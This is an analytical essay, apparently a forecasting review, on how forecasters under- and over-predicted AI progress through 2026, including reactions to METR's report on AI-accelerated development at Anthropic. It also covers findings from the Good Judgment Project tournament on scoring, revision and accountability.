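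Another defence is that AGI questions demand much more than a benchmark. Metaculus's question requires skill in robotics, which a model doesn't need to solve equations. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median LEAP expert expects this in 2050, if it happens this century. An expert can consistently hold that date and still admit she badly underestimated progress in programming.

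LEAP also asks whether most of its panellists will agree that AGI exists, so people are forecasting each other's opinions as well as the technology. According to readers' comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute has already had to correct its report on another question because of this. If everyone expects 30% of the panel to say that progress was rapid, that doesn't mean rapid progress has a 30% chance.

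Finally, people may doubt that benchmarks measure anything useful. This is a good reason to give benchmark scores a likelihood ratio close to 1, but only for people who held the doubt before the scores came in. If a forecaster cited slow progress on FrontierMath as a sign that AGI was far off, she can't dismiss the benchmark once models have nearly solved it.

It's hard to tell how much of Metaculus's delay these defences explain, because its median combines forecasts from about 1,900 people, many of whom may not have looked at the question for months. After the MATH result of 2022, one mathematician was surprised that the site's forecast date for AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had hardly moved, and wondered whether too few people were updating their forecasts. AI models reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

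### When AI would match the best forecasters

Forecasters have also predicted how soon AI would catch up with them. The institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems on questions about future events and compares them with superforecasters. In February 2026, the institute reported that the median superforecaster in LEAP expected AI to beat ForecastBench's superforecaster benchmark by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

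Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to that word. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many superforecasters who gave early dates also said the milestone would mean little. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI answers to newer questions. Many questions were about weather, sport or share prices, where fast access to data helps. New AI systems also entered every two weeks, so one might come out ahead by luck. The institute had mentioned much of this in its full report but not in its blog post.

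Good Judgment was right that the blog post left out something important, but the numbers were accurate, and the 2028 date soon looked too late. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute acknowledged that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts was becoming less reliable and that the results suggested a tie more than an AI win.

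Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) replied that the 2024 superforecasters had worked mostly alone and updated little, while superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment also suspected AI systems of copying prediction markets, since one earlier model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with market prices it had been shown. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but it didn't invent its objection to the 2024 comparison to excuse a loss, because superforecasters had raised it before AI caught up. Good Judgment said it would accept as a test a new contest with teams, updating and questions from real decision-makers.

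Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In the latest evidence, a contest with fresh human forecasts, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 a year earlier (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The four best individual forecasters were still human.

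At least one forecaster changed his mind in public. In 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that the best AI models still couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that they were close. By then he was working with a company that builds AI forecasters, which gave him more information but also an interest in the conclusion.

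### Why careful forecasters were too low

Cotra came third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey, so her errors are worth studying. In mid-January 2026 the best 50% time horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. She wasn't sure whether recent progress had been faster than that trend, so she raised her median forecast for the end of the year to 24 hours. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

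Twelve hours was already half of the 24 that Cotra had forecast for the end of the year, and ten months remained. Even if time horizons kept doubling only every seven months, they would reach about 32 hours by December. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure would be above 100 hours at the end of the year.

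That revision was fast and may have been too large. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its test had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. To get from 12 hours to 100 in ten months, time horizons would have to double every 3.3 months. Cotra had other reasons for her guess, such as AI agents writing a web browser from very precise instructions. But METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it may never be clear whether she was right.

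Todd reviewed his forecasts in October 2026 and found two mistakes behind those that were too low. One was that he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress would last. If, say, a time horizon of one hour doubled every seven months on the old trend and every four months on the new one, it would reach either 16 or 128 hours after 28 months. A forecast of 45 hours, halfway between them in doublings, would be wrong by a factor of nearly three whichever trend held.

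Still, a forecaster who can't tell which trend is right has good reason to average the two, and Todd's forecasts look worse because the faster trend continued. He would have been resisting revision if he had kept averaging after months of evidence for the faster trend, but he says he stopped by the end of 2025. In January 2026, Cotra also raised her forecast only part of the way towards the faster trend.

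Todd's other mistake was to misread low scores. If a model goes from 2% to 4% on a benchmark in six months, it's tempting to expect about two more points in the next six. But Todd points out that progress from 2% to 4% is about as large as progress from 10% to 20%, since each roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem. The table compares adding two points every six months with doubling the odds:

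| Time elapsed | Adding two points | Doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 2% |
| 6 months | 4% | 4% |
| 1 year | 6% | 8% |
| 2 years | 10% | 25% |
| 3 years | 14% | 57% |
| 4 years | 18% | 84% |
| 5 years | 22% | 95% |

The two forecasts differ by only two points after one year and by 43 after three, so early results hardly help to choose between them. The model in the last column improves at a constant rate, although its scores seem to take off in the second year and stall in the fifth. Something similar seems to have happened with real models. On FrontierMath, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, and the actual scores were 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Yet the top ECI score rose from 154 at the start of 2026 to 167 in September, fairly close to its earlier pace.

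Progress doesn't always follow the curve, and people can also rely on it too heavily. Some respondents to the 2025 survey thought SWE-bench Verified had reached the steep part of its curve and that scores would soon approach 90%, but the top score at the end of the year was 80.9%.

### Where forecasts ran ahead of events

Respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated public concern about technology threefold, and some expected it to surge as AI took people's jobs. By late 2026, AI had not greatly affected total employment or economic growth. Todd and most other forecasters had expected this, but it contradicted anyone who had inferred from benchmark scores that the economy would soon look very different. The heads of AI companies were also somewhat too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

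*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress, also predicted faster progress overall than occurred. Events moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. But its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd now thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 could be too high.

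Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 were closer to what happened than the one about time horizons. She had listed five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance. If she was well calibrated, AI should manage about five of the ten. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she counted three or four as met, or probably met, by mid-August. AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics, and several systems had achieved perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. But it was nowhere near being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and she wasn't sure it could manage a child's birthday party.

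Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but she didn't automatically raise her estimates for larger events, such as the full automation of AI research. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and tasks like that are also easier for AI.

### How many surprises were there?

Sarma and colleagues find the shift towards earlier AGI dates more convincing because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and forecasting models based on computing power, which they treat as independent. But the people behind all three read about the same new AI models, and often read each other's work.

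The same caution applies to benchmarks. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI has moved to a permanently faster trend, and five benchmark scores then beat her forecasts. If each result is three times as likely on the faster trend as on the old one, and the results are independent, her estimate should rise to 96%. If one new training method raised all five scores, they count as one surprise, and her estimate should rise only to 25%. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, which is why the ECI can summarise dozens of them in one number.

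The 2022 Google model, o3 at the end of 2024 and the AI agents of 2026 came years apart and involved different advances. That makes them better evidence that forecasters were too slow than three benchmarks that one model beat in the same week. But they are still only a few partly separate surprises, far fewer than the number of forecasts they proved wrong.

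## Reactions to METR's November 2026 report on faster AI development

On 5 November 2026 METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In response, some forecasters brought forward their dates for automated AI research by two or three years. Others said they had known this for months, or that METR had measured the wrong thing. Because they all had the same document, with the same passages missing, much of their disagreement must have come from what they already believed.

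### What METR measured

METR studied Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

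The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released.

Press accounts gave several different ranges for the result, which describe different kinds of uncertainty:

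| What METR estimated | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AECI scores since October 2025, relative to earlier growth | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same, under other reasonable ways of analysing the data | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 | |
| Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks in October 2026, relative to March 2024–October 2025 | about 2 | METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |

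The last row is a judgment based on everything METR saw, so its range isn't a confidence interval, although some readers took it for one.

METR offers two explanations for the smaller figure of 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its growth since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the speed-up. But it thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

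Employees gave much higher figures for their own work. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These answers came from informal polls on Slack, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company's overall speedup could be much smaller. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster but left the other half unchanged, because people still had to wait for training runs and agree on priorities, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

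### What the redactions mean

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the company down. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat, he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster.

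Readers responded differently to the redactions in METR's report. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought METR was implying that the redacted evidence made a stronger case than the published evidence. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, called the redactions irresponsible and based his analysis on companies that had published more.

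Anthropic had commercial reasons to redact this material whether it clearly showed a doubling or was hard to interpret, so the redactions barely favor either possibility. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming it was decisive.

It is more informative that METR's researchers reached this conclusion after seeing the material. According to Mowshowitz, they hadn't expected a large acceleration, and they had criticised Anthropic before. METR's May review of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026) found that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about risk, and criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. When sceptics change their minds after seeing private data, outsiders have some reason to do the same.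 But the team's members still disagreed, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes, and their data came from the company they were assessing.

METR also compared the private data with what Anthropic had told the public in August, and said the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

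### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

The *AI 2027* researchers made one of the largest revisions. They forecast when what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029, while Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected it in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change.

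From METR's estimate that the pace had doubled, with about 80% of the extra speed coming from AI, they first calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Their forecasting model simulates many possible paths for AI progress under different assumptions, such as how much automated coding speeds up research. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that the speed-up would reach 1.7 by November.

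The team then discarded every simulated path that didn't match the new estimate and looked at when the rest produced a Superhuman AI Researcher. Fewer than 4% of the paths in Kokotajlo's version reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November. The median date among the remaining paths was February 2027. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because most of the paths that reached 1.7 had been climbing more steeply than that.

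Discarding paths that contradict the evidence is a standard way to apply Bayes's rule, but it works only if the true path is likely to be among the simulations. A result with a 4% chance can occur even if the model is right, but it may also mean that the model is wrong. Suppose the team began 80% sure of its model, which gave a finding like METR's a 4% chance, while a rival explanation, such as a one-off jump at Anthropic, gave it a 20% chance. The team's confidence in its model should then fall to 44%, so the February 2027 answer would come from a model that the team should consider probably wrong.

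The calculation also depends on METR's estimate being accurate. Suppose METR was ten times as likely to estimate 1.7 if the real speed-up was at least 1.7 as it was if the real speed-up was smaller. Kokotajlo's model started with about a 4% chance of a speed-up that large, so METR's estimate should raise the chance to about 29%. A forecaster who trusts the model should therefore think the estimate is probably too high. Someone who doesn't trust the model can accept the estimate, but then has little reason to believe the model's predictions about what happens next.

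Filtering can show what the team's assumptions imply if METR is right, and that the team's August forecasts fit badly with METR's estimate, but not that AI research will keep accelerating as it does in the paths that survive the filter. Lifland and his colleagues said their search for the model's error was preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. They questioned many of the model's details but kept the broader frame, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

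Besides the filtered model, they used simpler methods that gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. One extrapolated the recent improvement in research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, with no further acceleration. Another extrapolated employees' reports of how much AI helped them, and a third extrapolated Anthropic's own figures for the share of its research that AI was doing. These methods draw on much of the same information from one company, so their agreement is only somewhat reassuring.

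### Was the revision overdue?

Mowshowitz said he had made only small changes to his forecasts because he had already made the large ones. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months, and six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had publicly estimated its acceleration at 1.5 times or more. He argued that anyone who now needed a major revision should have made it when this evidence came out.

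This charge fits people who had accepted the companies' figures, because METR's report made only a small change to what they knew: scores were growing at 1.9 times their old rate instead of 1.7. It is less fair to people who had distrusted the figures. They had some reason to, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and investors might like to hear that its technology was improving quickly. METR was a better source because it was an outside group with access to internal data, even though it used the company's own index. It can therefore be reasonable to have waited for its report before making most of the revision.

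Mowshowitz's claim to have seen this coming is harder to assess without dated forecasts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is a better record of what someone believed. Its author wrote in April that he would radically shorten his timelines if AI helped Anthropic's employees as much as quadrupling their working hours would, but he thought that was very unlikely to be true at the time. Mowshowitz reports that Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

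METR's report doesn't completely rule out Greenblatt's forecast. If the real acceleration is 1.3, which wouldn't surprise METR, and AI caused most of it, AI's contribution is within his range. Someone who moved her median by three years because of the central figure should move it much of the way back if later data support the low end.

Mowshowitz also worried that some people were revising too far and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, although he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed down. He thought plans should allow for both outcomes, because a small error in estimating how fast progress accelerates can change the forecast date a lot.

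### Other explanations for the speed-up

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong proposed a cause other than AI-assisted research. The frontier of the ordinary ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused the speed-up. Around the same time, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Developers train these models partly by rewarding correct answers, a method called reinforcement learning. The writer points out that the 2024 speed-up was mainly in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar amount, and Anthropic may just have adopted reinforcement learning on a large scale later.

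This explanation fits METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. It may also explain why the figure is smaller with every developer included, since OpenAI's speed-up came before October 2025. But METR had seen internal data when it judged that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. A late change in training methods could have started the faster growth, and AI assistance could then have become the main cause. A graph of benchmark scores alone can't separate the effects of the two.

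The shape of Anthropic's trend is also uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), used Claude to redraw METR's graph with a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This also fitted the points quite well, whereas a jump without faster growth afterwards did not. One person's quick refit is weak evidence, but it shows how much the multiple can depend on where someone draws the trend lines.

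The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano analysed companies' inputs to AI development. According to Naam's summary, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and it remains unclear how much came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

The two explanations also overlap. When Anthropic pays to run thousands of copies of Claude as research assistants, an economist could count this as higher spending, and METR could count it as AI speeding up research. They could agree on every figure and still give AI very different shares of the credit. To compare their answers, they would have to say what Anthropic would have done without the AI. It might have spent the same money on more researchers, or not spent it at all.

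### Short tasks in real work

Naam mainly objects that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI and Google have published their models' success rates on real internal tasks. Naam estimates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer than his estimates.

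Part of that gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the code may finish up to ten times faster. Even with the full factor of ten, the extrapolations would still be three or four times too high. But the size of the gap today matters less than whether it is closing. If task lengths really doubled every four months, AI would make up a threefold gap in about six months and a 33-fold gap in less than two years.

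Naam says the gap is widening. From June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. This is his best evidence because it concerns growth, but it covers only a few months. Researchers may also give better models harder work. If this year's 20-minute tasks are more difficult than last year's, the success rate can stay flat while the models improve.

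His data are also consistent with METR's estimate. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI was speeding up their work mainly as an assistant, with people still in charge, and an assistant can save a lot of time without being reliable. Suppose a task takes a researcher four hours, an AI succeeds at it half the time, and checking the result takes half an hour. If she always tries the AI first, she spends half an hour checking and, half the time, another four hours doing the task herself. She averages two and a half hours per task, 1.6 times as fast as working alone.

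Naam and METR can both be right, because AI could seldom complete long projects alone and still help Anthropic move twice as fast. Naam's evidence is a more serious problem for the AI Futures Project, whose forecast requires AI to go from helping researchers to replacing them within about a year. The first signs of that change should appear in real tasks.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, interpret fast benchmark progress differently. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods. Turning a better AI method into a reliable product and persuading organisations to change around it are both slower than inventing it.

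In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with members of the AI Futures Project. They agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably soon become too easy, and that an AI far more capable than today's would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. The list came out before METR's report, so it isn't a reply to it. But it implies that faster growth in benchmark scores isn't enough to refute the normal-technology view, and Narayanan and Kapoor had committed themselves to this before the scores came in.

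The frame is weaker when applied to AI research itself. Hospitals and law firms adopt new tools slowly because of regulation, liability and habit, but an AI company can give its staff a new model the day it finishes training. If the AI Futures Project is right, the decisive change will happen inside a few companies before the rest of the economy has adapted to the previous generation of models, and slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case would then depend on whether AI research has slow steps of its own, such as large experiments that better planning can't shorten. METR found no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in that finding.

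### Which observations would separate them

What caused Anthropic's speed-up and how quickly AI is getting better at real work are disputed questions of fact, and companies have data that could largely settle both. The other disagreements are about interpretation. Nobody disputes that Anthropic removed evidence or that benchmark scores have risen quickly, but people disagree about what the removals imply and how much they can infer about work that a computer can't mark from faster progress on tasks that it can.

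The AI Futures Project and Mowshowitz attached dates to their predictions. The other predictions below follow from people's arguments, though those people may not have put them this way.

| View | What should happen next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI's contribution grows well beyond 1.7, and AI can replace human researchers during 2027 | Through 2027 the pace stays near its current level or falls |
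| Mowshowitz | AI that can replace researchers, or something close to it, arrives by the end of 2028, with slightly less than even odds for 2027 | Nothing close exists by the end of 2028 |
| nostalgebraist | Anthropic's scores keep rising steadily at the new rate | Growth steepens again without a new training method |
| Imas and Garicano | The pace follows spending and other inputs | Progress stays fast or speeds up while growth in those inputs slows |
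| Naam | The length of real tasks that AI completes reliably keeps growing much more slowly than benchmark trends suggest | That length starts doubling every few months |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Large economic effects lag years behind benchmark scores | Companies hand whole occupations to AI within a year or two of its being able to do them |

The first two predictions assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If Anthropic slows down in 2027 and AI still can't replace its researchers, the AI Futures Project could say that the condition for its forecast was never met. That defence would be fair after a long, industry-wide pause, but weak if a single company had stopped a few training runs for two weeks. The forecasters could avoid a dispute over this by saying now how large a slowdown would excuse a missed forecast.

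## Scored forecasts and frequent small revisions

Arguments about who saw something coming are easier to settle if everybody wrote down a probability beforehand and agreed how to score it. In a forecasting tournament, organisers ask many questions about the near future, collect dated probabilities and score them once the outcomes are known.

The best-studied tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 with funding from IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community. Five university groups competed, and the Good Judgment Project won. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers for the project and ran experiments on them.

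### How to mark a probability

One early question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. The wording covered resignation, a lost confidence vote or any other means of departure, which left little room to dispute the outcome afterwards. A vaguer forecast, such as that Berlusconi was "in serious trouble", would have been impossible to score.

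The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Under this formula, a forecaster gets her best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.21. If she says 90% to sound decisive, or 50% to be safe, it is 0.25.

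A forecaster's score means little until it covers many questions. An analyst who rightly gives a coup a 20% chance when her colleagues say 2% will usually score worse than they do on a single question. Over twenty such questions, she will come out ahead about 79% of the time, because the coups that do happen worsen her colleagues' scores so much.

The Good Judgment Project also scored each day's standing forecast and averaged the results, which rewards people for revising early. Suppose two forecasters start at 20% on a question that stays open for 100 days. On day 30, evidence arrives that justifies 80%, and on day 100 the event happens. One forecaster revises to 80% on day 30 and the other on day 90. They finish with the same forecast, but the first gets the better score, 0.22 compared with 0.58.

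Daily scoring also penalises overreaction. A forecaster who jumps from 20% to 80% on a false rumour, and takes 20 days to go back, scores 0.16 if the event never happens. She would have scored 0.04 if she had ignored the rumour.

### What training and teamwork did

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years, which covered 199 questions. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and to receive either about 45 minutes of training or none. The training taught volunteers to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Everyone could see their own scores and a leaderboard.

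These are average scores from the second year. The project added the squared errors on "yes" and "no", which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so an answer of 50% scores 0.5.

| | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
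| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training alone cut forecasting error by about 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and both together by 28%. These are good results for 45 minutes of training and a website where teammates could share news articles and argue. On average, the teams did not fall into groupthink.

The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret. The project took the 60 best performers of the first year and put them in five teams, so their scores combine the effects of selection and teamwork. They were also more diligent, making 7.8 forecasts per question, while ordinary volunteers made fewer than two.

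Many volunteers made a forecast and never returned to it. During the first fifth of the period a question was open, people who said they were 100% sure were right only about 70% of the time. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to a lack of updating. But these forecasters were already overconfident when they entered 100%, and returning later would only have reduced the error.

### Do small revisions make people accurate?

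*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) uses data from all four years of the tournament to study how 515 volunteers, working alone on 481 questions, revised their forecasts. The average volunteer made two forecasts per question, 20 percentage points apart.

The researchers measured each person's habits on half of the questions and her accuracy on the other half, so that a lucky run on one set couldn't create a link between them. Then they split people by how often they revised and by how far. On the project's doubled scale, the groups scored as follows:

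| Revisions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

People who often returned to a question only to enter the same number again were slightly less accurate than others with similar habits.

Atanasov and colleagues warn against advising forecasters to revise in small steps. The people who made small revisions were already more accurate with their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent revisers were no better than anyone else at the start, but they had the best forecasts at the end. Small revisions therefore seem to be mostly a sign of a good first forecast, while frequent revision may improve accuracy. The benefit of frequent revision is still uncertain, because frequent revisers also followed more news links and knew more about politics.

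The researchers then recalculated the volunteers' final forecasts as if each revision had been smaller or larger. Shrinking the revisions made the scores up to 4% worse. Enlarging them by 20–30% improved the scores by about 0.3%, and 65% of the volunteers would have scored better with larger revisions. This suggests that the volunteers underreacted slightly.

That seems to contradict Augenblick and Rabin, who found that volunteers in the same tournament moved their forecasts too much. Both can be true of a forecaster whose first estimate is wrong. Say the evidence supports 20%, but she opens at 80%, later corrects herself to 40%, and the event doesn't happen. Her total movement is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, twice her initial uncertainty of 0.16, so by the movement test she changed her mind too much. Yet her main mistake was opening at 80%, and she should have moved further when she corrected it.

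Because the project assigned training at random, it offers some evidence about whether smaller revisions improve accuracy. Trained people made revisions that were 12% smaller, and Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the smaller revisions account for 29% of the benefit of training, with a range from 9% to 55%. But the project did not randomise the size of the revisions. If training gave people better first forecasts, their revisions would shrink and their scores would improve even if small revisions did nothing for accuracy. A direct test would randomly assign some people to return to every forecast each week.

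### When to jump

In September 2011 the tournament asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly how often such deaths had occurred in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks went by. They were right to lower them, because if the risk was constant, a 20% chance on 1 September should have fallen to about 4% by 11 December.

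On that day, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams finished with a score of 1.44 on a scale that runs to 2, where higher scores are worse, while untrained people working alone scored 1.31.

On a question like this, a good forecaster lowers her estimate many times by small amounts and occasionally raises it by a very large one. After the stabbing, she had to go from about 4% to nearly 100% at once. She should base the size of each revision on the evidence rather than on habit. If she thinks an event has a 5% chance and then sees evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 100, she should go straight to 84%.

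The tournament contained few such shocks. Among the questions with a clear status quo, 77% ended with no change. Gradual revision was the right approach on most questions, and small steps went with accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues also looked separately at questions where something did change or where the deadline didn't matter. The link between small steps and accuracy was only about a third as strong on those questions, and could have been chance. That comparison had far fewer forecasters, so it doesn't show that the link disappears. Still, the evidence for small steps is weakest for the kind of event that warnings are about.

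Atanasov and colleagues expect their result to carry over poorly to settings such as clinical trials, where information arrives rarely and all at once. Test results for new AI models often arrive the same way. Small revisions would have been a mistake on the day Google's 2022 model raised the record on the MATH benchmark from about 7% to 50%.

### Marking the reasoning or the result

A forecasting tournament judges people by results. Many organisations would rather judge how people reach their conclusions, because a careful analyst can be unlucky. Psychologists have also found in lab experiments that holding people responsible for outcomes can make them cling to failing investments and think less carefully.

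In its final season, the Good Judgment Project compared three kinds of accountability over ten months. It gave all forecasters the same training and randomly assigned them to three groups. It scored one group on accuracy and another on process. Half of the process score was based on habits such as how often people revised their forecasts and how much news they read, and half on other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning. The third group received both scores.

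The project then averaged the forecasts within each group. On the doubled scale, people accountable for results scored 0.28, those accountable for process 0.33, and those accountable for both 0.30. The gap between the results and process groups grew over the season. A group with no accountability did much worse, at 0.41, but the project hadn't properly matched its members with those in the other groups.

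Accountability for process did have one advantage. People who knew that others would rate their reasoning wrote explanations that helped readers improve their own forecasts more. An intelligence office needs such explanations as well as accurate forecasts, since a minister can't do much with a number alone. The reasoning was also rated in only one way, and a better method might have closed the gap in accuracy.

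It may be a mistake to judge people by results where chance dominates. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that accountability generally didn't improve judgments on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made them worse. Questions about coups and wars are often both. An office could score accuracy across its many routine forecasts, where luck evens out, and review the reasoning behind the rare ones.

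### Grading forecasts of AI

The AI Digest's yearly survey of AI forecasts works much like a tournament. People submit their answers in January, and the organisers grade them after the year ends. The 2026 survey, which closed on 25 January, covered benchmark scores, company revenues, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion.

In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland reports how his colleagues at the AI Futures Project ranked the year before on a leaderboard of 413 people. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. But Kokotajlo had answered before OpenAI announced o3, and he came eighth among the 138 people who did the same. Forecasts need to be compared with others made at the same time, because otherwise the advantage of answering later will look like skill.

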